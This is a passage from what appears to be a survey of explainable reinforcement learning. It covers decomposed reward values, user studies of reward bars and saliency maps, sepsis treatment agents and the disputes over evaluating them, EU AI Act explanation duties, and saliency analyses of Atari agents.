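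3. Leave out the smallest member of that set, which reduces the sum to 3. Then take the disadvantages, largest first, until they exceed 3. The battery is enough, at 3.2, and forms the negative set, MSX−. It shows why the exit reward could not have settled the matter without the parcels.

The explanation is therefore that the robot goes left because the exit and the parcels together outweigh the battery cost, and it leaves out time and collisions. If every difference favours the same action, both sets are empty. If every row is needed, the MSX is no shorter than the RDX.

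Like ordinary Q-values, the components accurately reflect the agent's final step but don't show how the network computed them, and they can be overestimates.

### What the components assume about later actions

A Q-value depends on what the agent does after the action, so the training rule has to use the same future behavior for every component. An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), instead trains each component as if the agent would go on to pursue that type of reward alone.

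Juozapaitis and colleagues show the effect in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. The HRA agent reached the cell just below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the game ended. Its components predicted the treasure reward for every move. They also predicted some gold for every move except the one onto the treasure, because that move ends the game. Hitting the wall therefore always looked better than taking the treasure, and the agent never went to get the gold.

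Their own rule, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), first finds the next action a⁺ with the highest total value and then moves every component towards

r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺)

All the components now estimate rewards for the same future behavior. The paper proves that, with a table of values and enough experience, each component converges to its correct value under the best policy. In Cliffworld, a version that replaced the table with a simple linear network for each reward type came close to the exact component values, while HRA's estimates stayed far from them.

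The split values also showed what influenced a competent agent in Lunar Lander, where a program lands a spacecraft. The reward in this game includes shaping rewards, extra terms that guide learning by favouring low speed or closeness to the landing pad. When the agent was near the pad and had to decide whether to fire its main engine, the MSX contained the shaping rewards for speed and distance. The rewards for landing and crashing had hardly any influence, although one would expect the crash penalty to decide the choice. A programmer would want to know this, because shaping rewards are only a means to a safe landing.

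### A test with 124 non-experts

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether split values help people who know little about AI. The agent plays a simplified strategy game in which it must attack one of four objects on the map at each decision point. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies suffer damage. After destroying an object, it moves to a new map with its remaining health. There are six reward types, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities). A separate neural network predicts each type of reward, and the agent picks the action with the highest predicted total.

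The researchers compared four groups. The control group saw only the game, the agent's actions and the score. A second group also saw reward bars, which show the six components of each possible action's value. A third group instead saw saliency maps, which show the parts of the input that most affect an agent's output, and a fourth saw both. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, such as turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much each predicted reward changed.

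The 124 participants came from Oregon State University, and none had majored in computer science or taken an AI course. They all worked through the same 14 decision points. At each one, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice with the explanation for their condition. At the end, they described in writing how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct ideas.

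People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the control group (p = .005, so a difference this large would arise by chance in about 1 in 200 such studies if the explanations had no effect). To separate the two effects, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and found a significant difference (p = .0123). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker, since the same comparison gave p = .0858, which misses the usual threshold of .05.

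Part of that advantage may come from the study's tutorial, which introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tries to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars. The maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 who noticed this, 10 had seen the maps.

The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's next move, and no group improved over the session. The results varied with the situation:

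- At four decision points, at least 75 per cent of the control group predicted correctly, so there was little left to explain.
- At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than random guessing. At one of these, everyone who had seen only the reward bars was wrong, apparently because the bars did not show how much the agent's own health mattered.
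- At another, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere instead of protecting an ally, and 77 per cent of participants got it wrong. Of those who got it right, 68 per cent had seen the bars.
- At three more, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen.

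The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In this study, an explanation that helped participants describe the agent's general approach sometimes made it harder for them to predict its next move.

### Exaggerated penalties for harming allies

The bars also exposed a fault in the agent's values, which predicted heavy losses from damage to friendly forts, often even for actions that attacked an enemy. Yet the trained agent seemed never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Eight participants noticed what the paper calls the agent's "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars. About half of all participants had seen the bars, so the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 250. However, the researchers picked this pattern out of 18 categories of remark, which makes a coincidence more likely.

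Anderson and colleagues traced the fault to the training algorithm, SARSA. SARSA updates a value using the next action the agent actually takes, including random exploration, whereas Q-learning updates it as if the agent will take the best next action. The agent was still choosing randomly at least 10 per cent of the time when training ended, and some of those random choices hit allies. Its values therefore included penalties for accidents that no longer happened once exploration was switched off.

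The bars therefore accurately showed the numbers that determined the agent's choice, but they were a poor forecast of what would happen. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that less exploration would not solve the problem, because the agent has to try inferior actions to learn accurate values for them. Their drQ rule avoids the problem by calculating values as if the agent will follow its best policy from the next step on, however much it explores during training.

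### Which future a value refers to

Even a split Q-value doesn't show where the agent will go to collect its rewards. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* proves that values alone cannot always reveal this, using a short chain of choices with no discounting. From the starting state s₀, the agent can go up to s₁ or down to s₂, and neither move gives a reward. From either state, moving in the same direction again gives a reward of 2, and reversing direction gives 1.

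The agent can therefore collect a total reward of 2 by going up twice or down twice. Both actions at s₀ have a value of 2, so an analyst cannot determine the route from that number alone.

The ambiguity depends on such ties, because if a single action is best in every state, someone who knows the rules of the environment can trace the route by following the highest values. Running the agent in a simulator shows the route even more directly. But the paper is about the future that the value reflects, which was learned from training experience and can differ from what the agent would meet in a simulation.

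Its blackjack example shows the difference with an agent that learned from a small, fixed set of past hands. The agent overestimated its chance of going bust (exceeding 21 and losing) if it took another card, so it stopped too early. A simulation with fair cards shows how often the agent would really go bust, but doesn't explain why it stopped early.

The remedy is to record the expected future during training. The paper calls this record a belief map, H. For each state and action, H(s,a) lists how often the agent can expect to reach every other state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. The update copies the Q-learning rule, with a mark in place of the reward:

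H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

Here 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. Multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that state and action, and adding up the results, gives back the Q-value:

H(s,a) · R = Q(s,a)

In the chain, the map for going up at s₀ has a 1 for that move and a 1 for going up at s₁. The map for going down has a 1 for each of the two downward moves. Multiplying either map by the rewards gives a total of 2, but the maps differ, so they preserve the information that the Q-values lose.

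The equation holds throughout training if the agent stores both Q and H in tables that start at zero. Both sides are then zero at the start, and every update changes them by the same proportion and in the same direction, so they stay equal. If the tables start with random numbers, the equation may not hold at first, but the map still converges to the true visit counts.

Deep networks start with random weights, so the first step of the proof fails. The second step fails too, because updating one entry in a network also changes others, and the networks for Q and H make different errors. The map is then a separate estimate that is not guaranteed to agree with the Q-values. In a simulated taxi task, the deep-network maps still looked sensible, narrowing from several possible routes to one as the taxi approached its destination. The paper warns, however, that such a map could misrepresent an agent's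 intention.

Size is a further obstacle. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the researchers divided the continuous states into 162 groups, and the network for H still needed 648 outputs for two actions. A map with an entry for every possible Atari screen would be infeasible. The researchers suggest mapping a small set of human concepts instead, such as whether a chess piece is pinned, but did not test this.

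### When the rewards arrive

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, split Q-values by time, which is practical for Atari games because it doesn't require a list of states. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up is worth 3.26 and going down 3.52. The split values are

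up: [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26]
down: [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81]

Both routes pay 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins arrive sooner.

For each action, the network outputs N + 1 numbers, which are the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps and the total expected discounted reward after that. Training compares the first entry with the reward actually received. It compares each later entry with γ times the entry one place earlier in the next state's list, because a reward three steps away now will be two steps away after the next move. Training on the total alone did not work, because many different lists have the same sum.

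The researchers retrained existing DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man to output such lists. With 25 future steps, the retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals in all three games, and training was about 10 per cent slower. The lists describe the retrained agents, so they explain the originals only to the extent that the two behave alike.

The agents used for the explanations predicted rewards up to 40 steps ahead. In Space Invaders, the predicted rewards came every eight or nine steps. The first were sharply timed, but later ones were spread over several steps as the timing became less certain. In Seaquest, the predicted reward came sooner for "fire" than for "do nothing", with little difference after that. The choice affected when the agent would hit its target more than whether it would. Saliency maps for individual rewards showed that the ball in Breakout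 mattered most for the next reward, while the remaining bricks mattered more for a reward 40 steps away.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in a later user study, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation. When shown the expected rewards over 40 steps as text and a chart, people were right 34.9 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. They identified the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. That agent accounted for about two-thirds of the gain over guessing, and accuracy for the other three was close to chance.

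Videos of the agent's past actions in similar situations did better, at 53.0 per cent, while saliency maps scored 22.5 per cent. People were often overconfident, and their accuracy was unrelated to how well they said they understood an explanation. From a list of future rewards, people can see when points will come but have to work out what the points are for. Splitting the rewards by type gives them that information. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines the two, giving the expected reward of each type at each future step.

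### Splitting the critic of a policy-gradient agent

All the agents in this section so far choose actions by their Q-values. How much of the approach works for a policy-gradient agent depends on what its critic estimates. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) adapted the approach to soft actor-critic, whose critic estimates Q(s,a). They gave the critic one output per reward type, treated the entropy bonus as an extra type, and trained the actor on the total. A simple version performed worse than ordinary soft actor-critic, but a corrected one slightly outperformed it across eight tasks.

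Their agents choose from a continuous range of actions, so there is no list of alternatives to compare. The researchers instead measure the influence of each reward type by how much the critic's preferred adjustment to the current action would change without it. For component i this is

I_i(s) = λ ‖ ∇_a Q(s,a) − ∇_a Q₋ᵢ(s,a) ‖

where Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇_a is the direction in which a small change to the action raises the value fastest, and λ is a step size. A reward type can be large and still have almost no influence, if the agent will receive it whatever it does.

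This measure helped diagnose a problem in an agent learning to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the agent tended to stand still. The researchers cut the penalty to a hundredth of its normal weight and then raised it gradually, and the agent made significantly more progress early on. Because changing the penalty changed the behaviour, this result is better evidence for the diagnosis than a plausible-looking chart.

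PPO's critic usually estimates V(s), which can be split by reward type or by time in the same way. Towers and colleagues give the equations for the split by time. But a split V describes the expected future under the current policy without comparing actions. At the robot's junction, it would predict battery use close to that of going left, because the robot goes left nine times in ten. It would not show that going right avoids most of that use. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that when a method trains its policy on observed returns, as PPO largely does, the critic's predictions are less closely linked to the agent's decisions.

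Some successful agents have had split critics for years. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an agent from the Chinese company Tencent that plays Honor of Kings, a strategy game between two teams of five. It trained with a variant of PPO and won 40 of 42 matches against professionals. Its critic had separate outputs for five types of reward: farming, kills and deaths, damage, attacks on buildings, and winning. But the agent used only its policy network during play, and the critic's predictions could depend on information it received about opponents that was hidden from the policy.

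Recent extensions of PPO split the critic further, again to improve training. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, estimate one state value per reward term and calculate a separate advantage for each. In its simplest, one-step form, the advantage for type k is

A_k = r_k + γ V_k(s′) − V_k(s)

Suppose the critic predicts a battery reward of −3.8 at the junction. Going left costs 0.4, and the critic then predicts −3.6, or −3.56 after discounting. The battery advantage is −0.4 − 3.56 + 3.8, or about −0.16, so going left used slightly more battery than expected. The RDX difference was −3.2 because it compared left with right, whereas the advantage compares left with the policy's average, which is close to the value of going left because the policy nearly always does so.

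Such figures could show which type of reward made training favour an action, if the reader knows how the algorithm scaled them. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses three critics for a legged robot with an arm and normalises each critic's advantages before adding them, so the advantages are no longer in units of reward. Munn and colleagues scale all the components by the same factor, which preserves their proportions. *PUMA* (2026), which trains a four-legged robot to cross obstacles, also uses a critic for each group of rewards and combines their advantages to update the policy.

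With a simulator and a critic that splits V by reward type, one can compute a Q-value for each action and reward type, which gives a full set of reward bars for a PPO agent. If the critic is not split, one can run the policy onwards from each action and total the rewards by type, which requires only a reward function written in separate terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025) has a language model rewrite the reward code in that form. Unlike the strategy-game agent's bars, these bars are not the numbers the agent compared when it chose an action.

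## Learned treatment policies for sepsis

Anyone can check an Atari agent's action value by restarting the game, forcing the action and counting the points. Nobody can rerun a patient's treatment this way, so clinicians have to rely more on a medical system's explanations. Two systems that recommend treatment for sepsis show how far such explanations can be relied on. Both are value-based, and one stores its values in a table instead of a neural network, which makes its outputs about as readable as a reinforcement-learning agent's can be.

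Sepsis is an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, and too much fluid can do harm.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, described an agent that learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. It never treated anyone. The researchers built it in five steps:

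1. Cut each patient's record, up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into 4-hour steps. Describe each step by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, laboratory results and fluids received.
2. Group the steps into 750 clusters with the k-means algorithm. Each cluster is a state, and two further states stand for death and discharge.
3. Sort the doses into a grid of five fluid levels by five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 actions. The lowest level of each is no drug at all.
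4. Count how often each action in each state led to each other state, and leave out transitions seen fewer than five times.
5. Give a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with γ at 0.99. Then compute the action values by policy iteration, which works out the values of the current policy, switches to the best action in every state, and repeats until nothing changes.

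The result is a table of Q-values with a row for each state and a column for each dose combination. The agent recommends the combination with the highest value. The researchers built 500 such models from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest conservative estimate of performance. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, they estimated the value of its policy at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' policy. It recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the doctors.

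### What a doctor can read from the table

A doctor could read the values as chances of survival. If the outcome were immediate, a dose with an 80 per cent chance of survival would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, so the doctor could convert each dose's value back into a chance of survival and see how much lower it would be with each alternative. Discounting makes the conversion slightly less exact. With the outcome ten steps away, the same 80 per cent chance is worth only 54, so a difference in value between two doses can reflect timing as well as survival.

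The table doesn't show why a patient is in a particular state. The clustering uses all the variables together, whether or not they matter for the choice of dose. Two patients in the same state get the same recommendation even if they differ in something a doctor would consider decisive. A deep Q-network doesn't use clusters. The review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes one for the same 25 dose combinations, trained with Double DQN. But without clusters, nobody can look up a patient's state in a list or count similar cases.

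A value also doesn't show how many cases support it. The training set had 13,666 patients with about 14 steps each, or roughly 197,000 steps for 18,750 combinations of state and dose. That averages ten or eleven examples per combination, but doctors don't use all doses equally. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* found that clinicians avoided vasopressors about 85 per cent of the time. At that rate, the 20 dose combinations that include a vasopressor would average two examples each per state.

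The AI Clinician's developers limited this problem by restricting the agent to doses that doctors gave fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) report in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, that doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, they had chosen it less often, which means about 13 examples or fewer in a state of average size. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates also favours doses that were followed by good outcomes by chance, a bias that also affects Q-learning on Atari. A doctor looking at a value of 70 can't tell whether it comes from a dozen cases or several hundred.

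### The dispute over the evaluation

The researchers could not let the agent treat patients, so they estimated its performance from patients whom doctors had treated. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient a weight. At every step, it multiplies the weight by the probability that the agent would give the recorded dose, divided by the probability that the doctors would. The researchers had the agent follow its recommendation 99 per cent of the time and spread the remaining 1 per cent over the other 24 doses. A single recorded dose that differs from the agent's recommendation therefore makes a patient's weight hundreds of times smaller.

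The estimate then depends on the few patients whose doctors happened to do nearly everything the agent would have done. If the agent and doctor had a 50% chance of agreeing at each step, independently of the other steps, only about one patient in 16,000 would match over 14 steps, or about five of the 79,073. Real agreement is not independent from step to step, and it may be concentrated among patients who needed little treatment.

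Jeter et al. (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained their own model on 5,366 patients and found that a policy of never giving any drug usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the scoring method discards every patient who received a drug when it evaluates such a policy, which leaves only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited from this, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. Their reply is reasonable but incomplete, because they concede that the method can favour a policy because of which patients it keeps. A more direct defence would have shown how ill the patients weighted most heavily in the AI Clinician's score were.

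Jeter et al. also asked how well the table of transitions fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients, treated as the doctors had treated the real ones, and got a mortality of 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in reality. This match supports the model for common treatments but is little evidence about doses that doctors rarely gave, where the agent's advice differs most from practice.

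The hardest disagreement was about patients with normal blood pressure, for whom the agent sometimes recommended vasopressors. The critics considered this dangerous, while the developers interpreted it as a strategy of giving low doses early. The developers cited a trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment controlled shock better, but accepted that the agent "could have learnt some incorrect decisions". The Q-values cannot settle the disagreement, because the recommendation would have a high Q-value whether it was a real discovery or an artefact of the data.

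In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues called the agent's decisions "individualized and clinically interpretable". As evidence, they trained a separate model, a random forest, to predict whether the agent would recommend each drug, and ranked the variables by how much they helped the prediction. In a later reply, they agreed that this ranking does not explain the recommendation for an individual patient. They also said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use.

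### An explanation that changed nothing

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, tested the AI Clinician's advice on 86 intensive-care doctors. Each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 16 patients on a computer, the first four as practice. Depending on the patient, they saw the medical data alone, the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, or the AI's recommended doses with or without an explanation.

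| Extra information | Average change in fluid dose (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (µg/kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes are relative to the doses that doctors chose for the same patients when they saw only the patient data. They were statistically significant when doctors saw either kind of AI advice, but not when they saw the other doctors' doses. Adding the explanation to the AI advice made no appreciable difference. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at about 2 out of 5, and those who rated it higher did not follow the explained advice more closely.

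The explanation's content may account for this. It listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the centre of the assigned cluster. From this, a doctor can see why the patient is considered typical of the state, but not why a particular dose suits that state. Some doctors commented that the listed variables made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues suggest other causes too, including that the recommendation alone may already have persuaded everyone who could be persuaded.

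A larger shift would not necessarily have been a success, because a good explanation should make doctors follow sound advice more often and bad advice less often. The study had no agreed correct dose, so its results could not show whether doctors were following sound advice or bad. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) provides a standard by having experts score the treatments on a two-dimensional grid, which lets researchers count how often doctors choose the best one.

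### When to start vasopressin

Norepinephrine is the usual first vasopressor in septic shock, the stage of sepsis in which blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors can add a second, vasopressin, but have little evidence about when to start it. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained an agent to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025). They used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested the resulting rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

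The study used fitted Q-iteration, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by clinicians. This algorithm uses the same target as Q-learning but learns from a fixed set of records. Each round trains a model to predict the target for every recorded hour, using the previous round's model to estimate the value of the next state. That estimate can come from an action no doctor took in a similar situation, and the clinicians object that nothing penalised such unsupported choices.

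The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of the test patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. The median norepinephrine dose when vasopressin was started would have been 0.20 µg/kg per minute under the rule, compared with 0.37 under the doctors. In hours when the doctor's action matched the rule, the odds of dying in hospital were 19 per cent lower after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

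To explain the rule, the researchers used SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs by each input's average effect on it. The four most influential inputs were the time since shock began, a score for organ failure, the norepinephrine dose and the blood lactate level. Doctors already watch all four, which is reassuring, but the ranking gives no threshold at which to act. The rule apparently doesn't reduce to a single threshold, since the three simple rules the researchers tried, such as starting when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, were all associated with higher mortality than the doctors' actual decisions.

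The reward needs as much scrutiny as the inputs. The agent gained one point for each hour the patient survived and lost 20 for a death. It also gained three points when the organ-failure score improved, and one point each for improvements in blood pressure, lactate and norepinephrine dose. The Bottom Line points out that, on the survival and death terms alone, a patient who dies after 44 hours scores the same 24 points as one who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours. Because the reward is a sum of terms, the developers could have split the Q-values by type of reward, as in the strategy-game agent. A doctor could then have seen whether a recommendation to start came from expected survival or from an expected improvement in blood pressure.

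The mortality result was also fragile, losing statistical significance when the researchers gave the reward terms equal weight, used two-hour steps, or lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.95. The rule and the doctors both chose vasopressin for 2,362 patients, but they chose the same hour for only 14 per cent of them. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

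All these results come from past records. Imperial College London announced a plan in 2018 to trial the AI Clinician in UK hospitals, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. In 2023, Nagendran and colleagues described its prospective evaluation as ongoing. The vasopressin team plans to use its model in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Kalimouttou and colleagues say randomised trials are needed before bedside use.

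### Why opacity matters once a system is in use

Developers need explanations to find errors before release. The AI Clinician's team anticipated one source of error and removed patients whose treatment had been withdrawn. Doctors stop vasopressors when they judge further treatment futile, and an agent could learn spurious lessons from those records. Performance figures alone may not expose a problem that nobody anticipated, especially if the test records contain the same flaw. Some agents that do well in training also fail in new settings.

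Opacity also makes it harder to assign responsibility. *Artificial intelligence in health care* uses the AI Clinician to argue that doctors control and understand such a system's decisions less than the usual practices of accountability assume. Yet in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, which used a physical simulation, physicians changed their prescription in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. If a patient dies after such a change, an investigator has to establish whether the cause was a wrong laboratory value, a badly formed state, a Q-value based on little data or the doctor's own judgement, because a different person is responsible for each.

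A patient or doctor who wants to contest a treatment decision needs to know the specific reason for it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) observes that the effect of treatment on an individual with sepsis is largely unknowable, so a patient's death or recovery seldom shows whether the decision was good.

Certification is also difficult because a regulator must judge how a system will treat patients unlike those in its tests. If a policy is simple enough for formal verification, the developer can prove that it stays within set limits. Otherwise, the regulator has to rely on testing, monitoring and whatever explanation the developer can supply.

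A good trial would be stronger grounds for using the vasopressin rule than any SHAP chart. Medicine accepts many drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, provided that trials show they work. The doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment seem to have taken a similar view, rating the importance of randomised-trial evidence at 3.3 out of 5. But a trial measures average benefit, and doctors still have to recognise the patients for whom the advice is wrong.

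### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, and three of its articles relate to explanation. An amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex) postponed two of those articles. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Article | Duty | Applies to systems listed in Annex III from | Applies to medical devices from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output, and supply instructions | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
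| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output correctly and override it | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | The organisation using the system must explain its role in a decision to a person whom the decision significantly harms | 2 August 2026 | Not covered as such |

Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Software that recommends drug doses would normally be high-risk as a medical device instead, and Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that such devices remain in the high-risk regime. A hospital would therefore be entitled to interpretable output from a sepsis system, but the patient would normally have no right to an explanation under Article 86. Data-protection law is little help because its rule on automated decisions covers only those made without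 a human, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes.

Even for the uses in Annex III, Article 86 may have little effect at first. The consolidated text in EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amendment did not change the article's application date. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification don't apply until December 2027.

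Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments with doctors suggest that showing an explanation will not achieve this by itself. The Act does not prescribe a technique, so a provider could offer action values, SHAP charts or a readable policy, but would have to show that users can interpret the output.

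US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In European aviation, Articles 13 and 14 apply only indirectly. The amending regulation requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

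None of these provisions distinguishes value-based from policy-gradient systems. The closest is a code in the amending regulation for the bodies that assess high-risk AI. It covers systems that "learn from their environment", which would include both kinds. The same legal duties would apply to a sepsis system trained by policy gradient as to the AI Clinician, but its developer would need a critic or a separate model to tell doctors the expected survival under each dose.

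## Actor-critic agents for Atari games and the maps of what they look at

A policy-gradient agent has no action values to inspect, but researchers can test which parts of its input affect its output. A saliency map displays the result as a coloured layer over the game screen. The test needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on a policy network as well as on a Q-learner. The maps are easy to make, but later experiments contradicted several conclusions drawn from them.

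### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for agents trained with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2016. Each agent is a single network. Four layers of image filters process the current frame, and a memory layer of 256 units carries information from earlier frames. The actor and the critic share every layer except the last, which outputs a logit for each action and an estimate of V(s).

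The researchers made a map of one frame in four steps:

1. Blur a small round patch of the current frame, leaving earlier frames sharp. A blur removes detail without adding new edges or colours, as a grey square would.
2. Run the network on the original frame and on the blurred one.
3. Score the patch as half the sum of the squared changes in the logits, where z is a logit before the blur and z′ the same logit after it:

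S_actor = ½ Σ (z_a − z′_a)²

4. Repeat for patches centred five pixels apart, and colour the frame by score.

A second map does the same for the critic, using its value estimate:

S_critic = ½ (V − V′)²

Greydanus and colleagues compared logits because probabilities gave less sharp maps. But the formula also counts changes that don't affect the agent's behaviour. A blur that raises all three logits at the robot's junction by 1 scores ½ (1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5, although every probability stays the same. A blur that lowers only the logit for going left, from 4 to 3, scores 0.5, although the probability of going left falls from 0.91 to 0.79. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring would fix this. Because the changes are squared, the score also doesn't show whether the blur made the chosen action more or less likely.

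### What the maps seemed to show

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. The maps showed that while the ball approached and the agent positioned its paddle, the actor's output depended on little except that paddle. After the shot, it depended almost entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had overfitted to this opponent, learning a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent always behave in the same way. After watching it play, but before seeing the maps, they had thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

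This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing how the opponent plays. A simpler explanation for the map is that the blur affects a single frame, while the memory layer still holds the ball's earlier path, so the agent could track the ball without depending on any one view of it. When they shrank the values in the memory by 1 per cent, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

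The maps were more useful for an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. Blurring a ghost had little effect on the agent's policy. This led the researchers to examine the reward function, which showed that the agent lost no points when a ghost caught it.

The researchers also tested the method on agents that they had trained to rely on a known cue. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, which encoded the move an expert agent would make. One group of agents learned to copy the expert from these frames. A control group learned from frames with random hint pixels, so those agents had to rely on the game itself. All the agents scored at least as well as humans, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games tested. The test shows that the method can find a known dependence in a policy network. It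 does not show how often reinforcement learning creates one, because these agents learned by imitation instead of from rewards.

Thirty-one students then watched a hint-pixel agent and a control agent play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who judged the control agent more robust rose from 35.5 to 58.1 per cent (11 to 18 students), while the share who chose the hint-pixel agent fell from 48.4 to 25.8 per cent. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for part of the change. However, students who switched generally cited the agent's attention to "the green dots". This was also an easy case, because the hint pixels were well away from the ball and the paddle. The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker in the strategy-game study, which combined them with reward bars.

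### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Few claims based on saliency maps have been checked with anything like the hint pixels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about Atari agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence. Some were hard to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

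Atrey and colleagues also objected that a blurred patch produces a screen the game would never show. They therefore changed the game's state and let the game draw the new screen. They used Toybox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which researchers can move objects and alter the score. If an agent has learned to recognise a tunnel, for example, the tunnel should remain salient when it is moved. They trained agents for two games with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and tested three claims.

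In Breakout, the saliency of a half-finished tunnel through the bricks depended heavily on the tunnel's position. The tunnel's brightness on the map had been taken as evidence that the agent aims the ball at the gap. But the tunnel became less salient when researchers moved the wall and tunnel left, and more salient when they moved them right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

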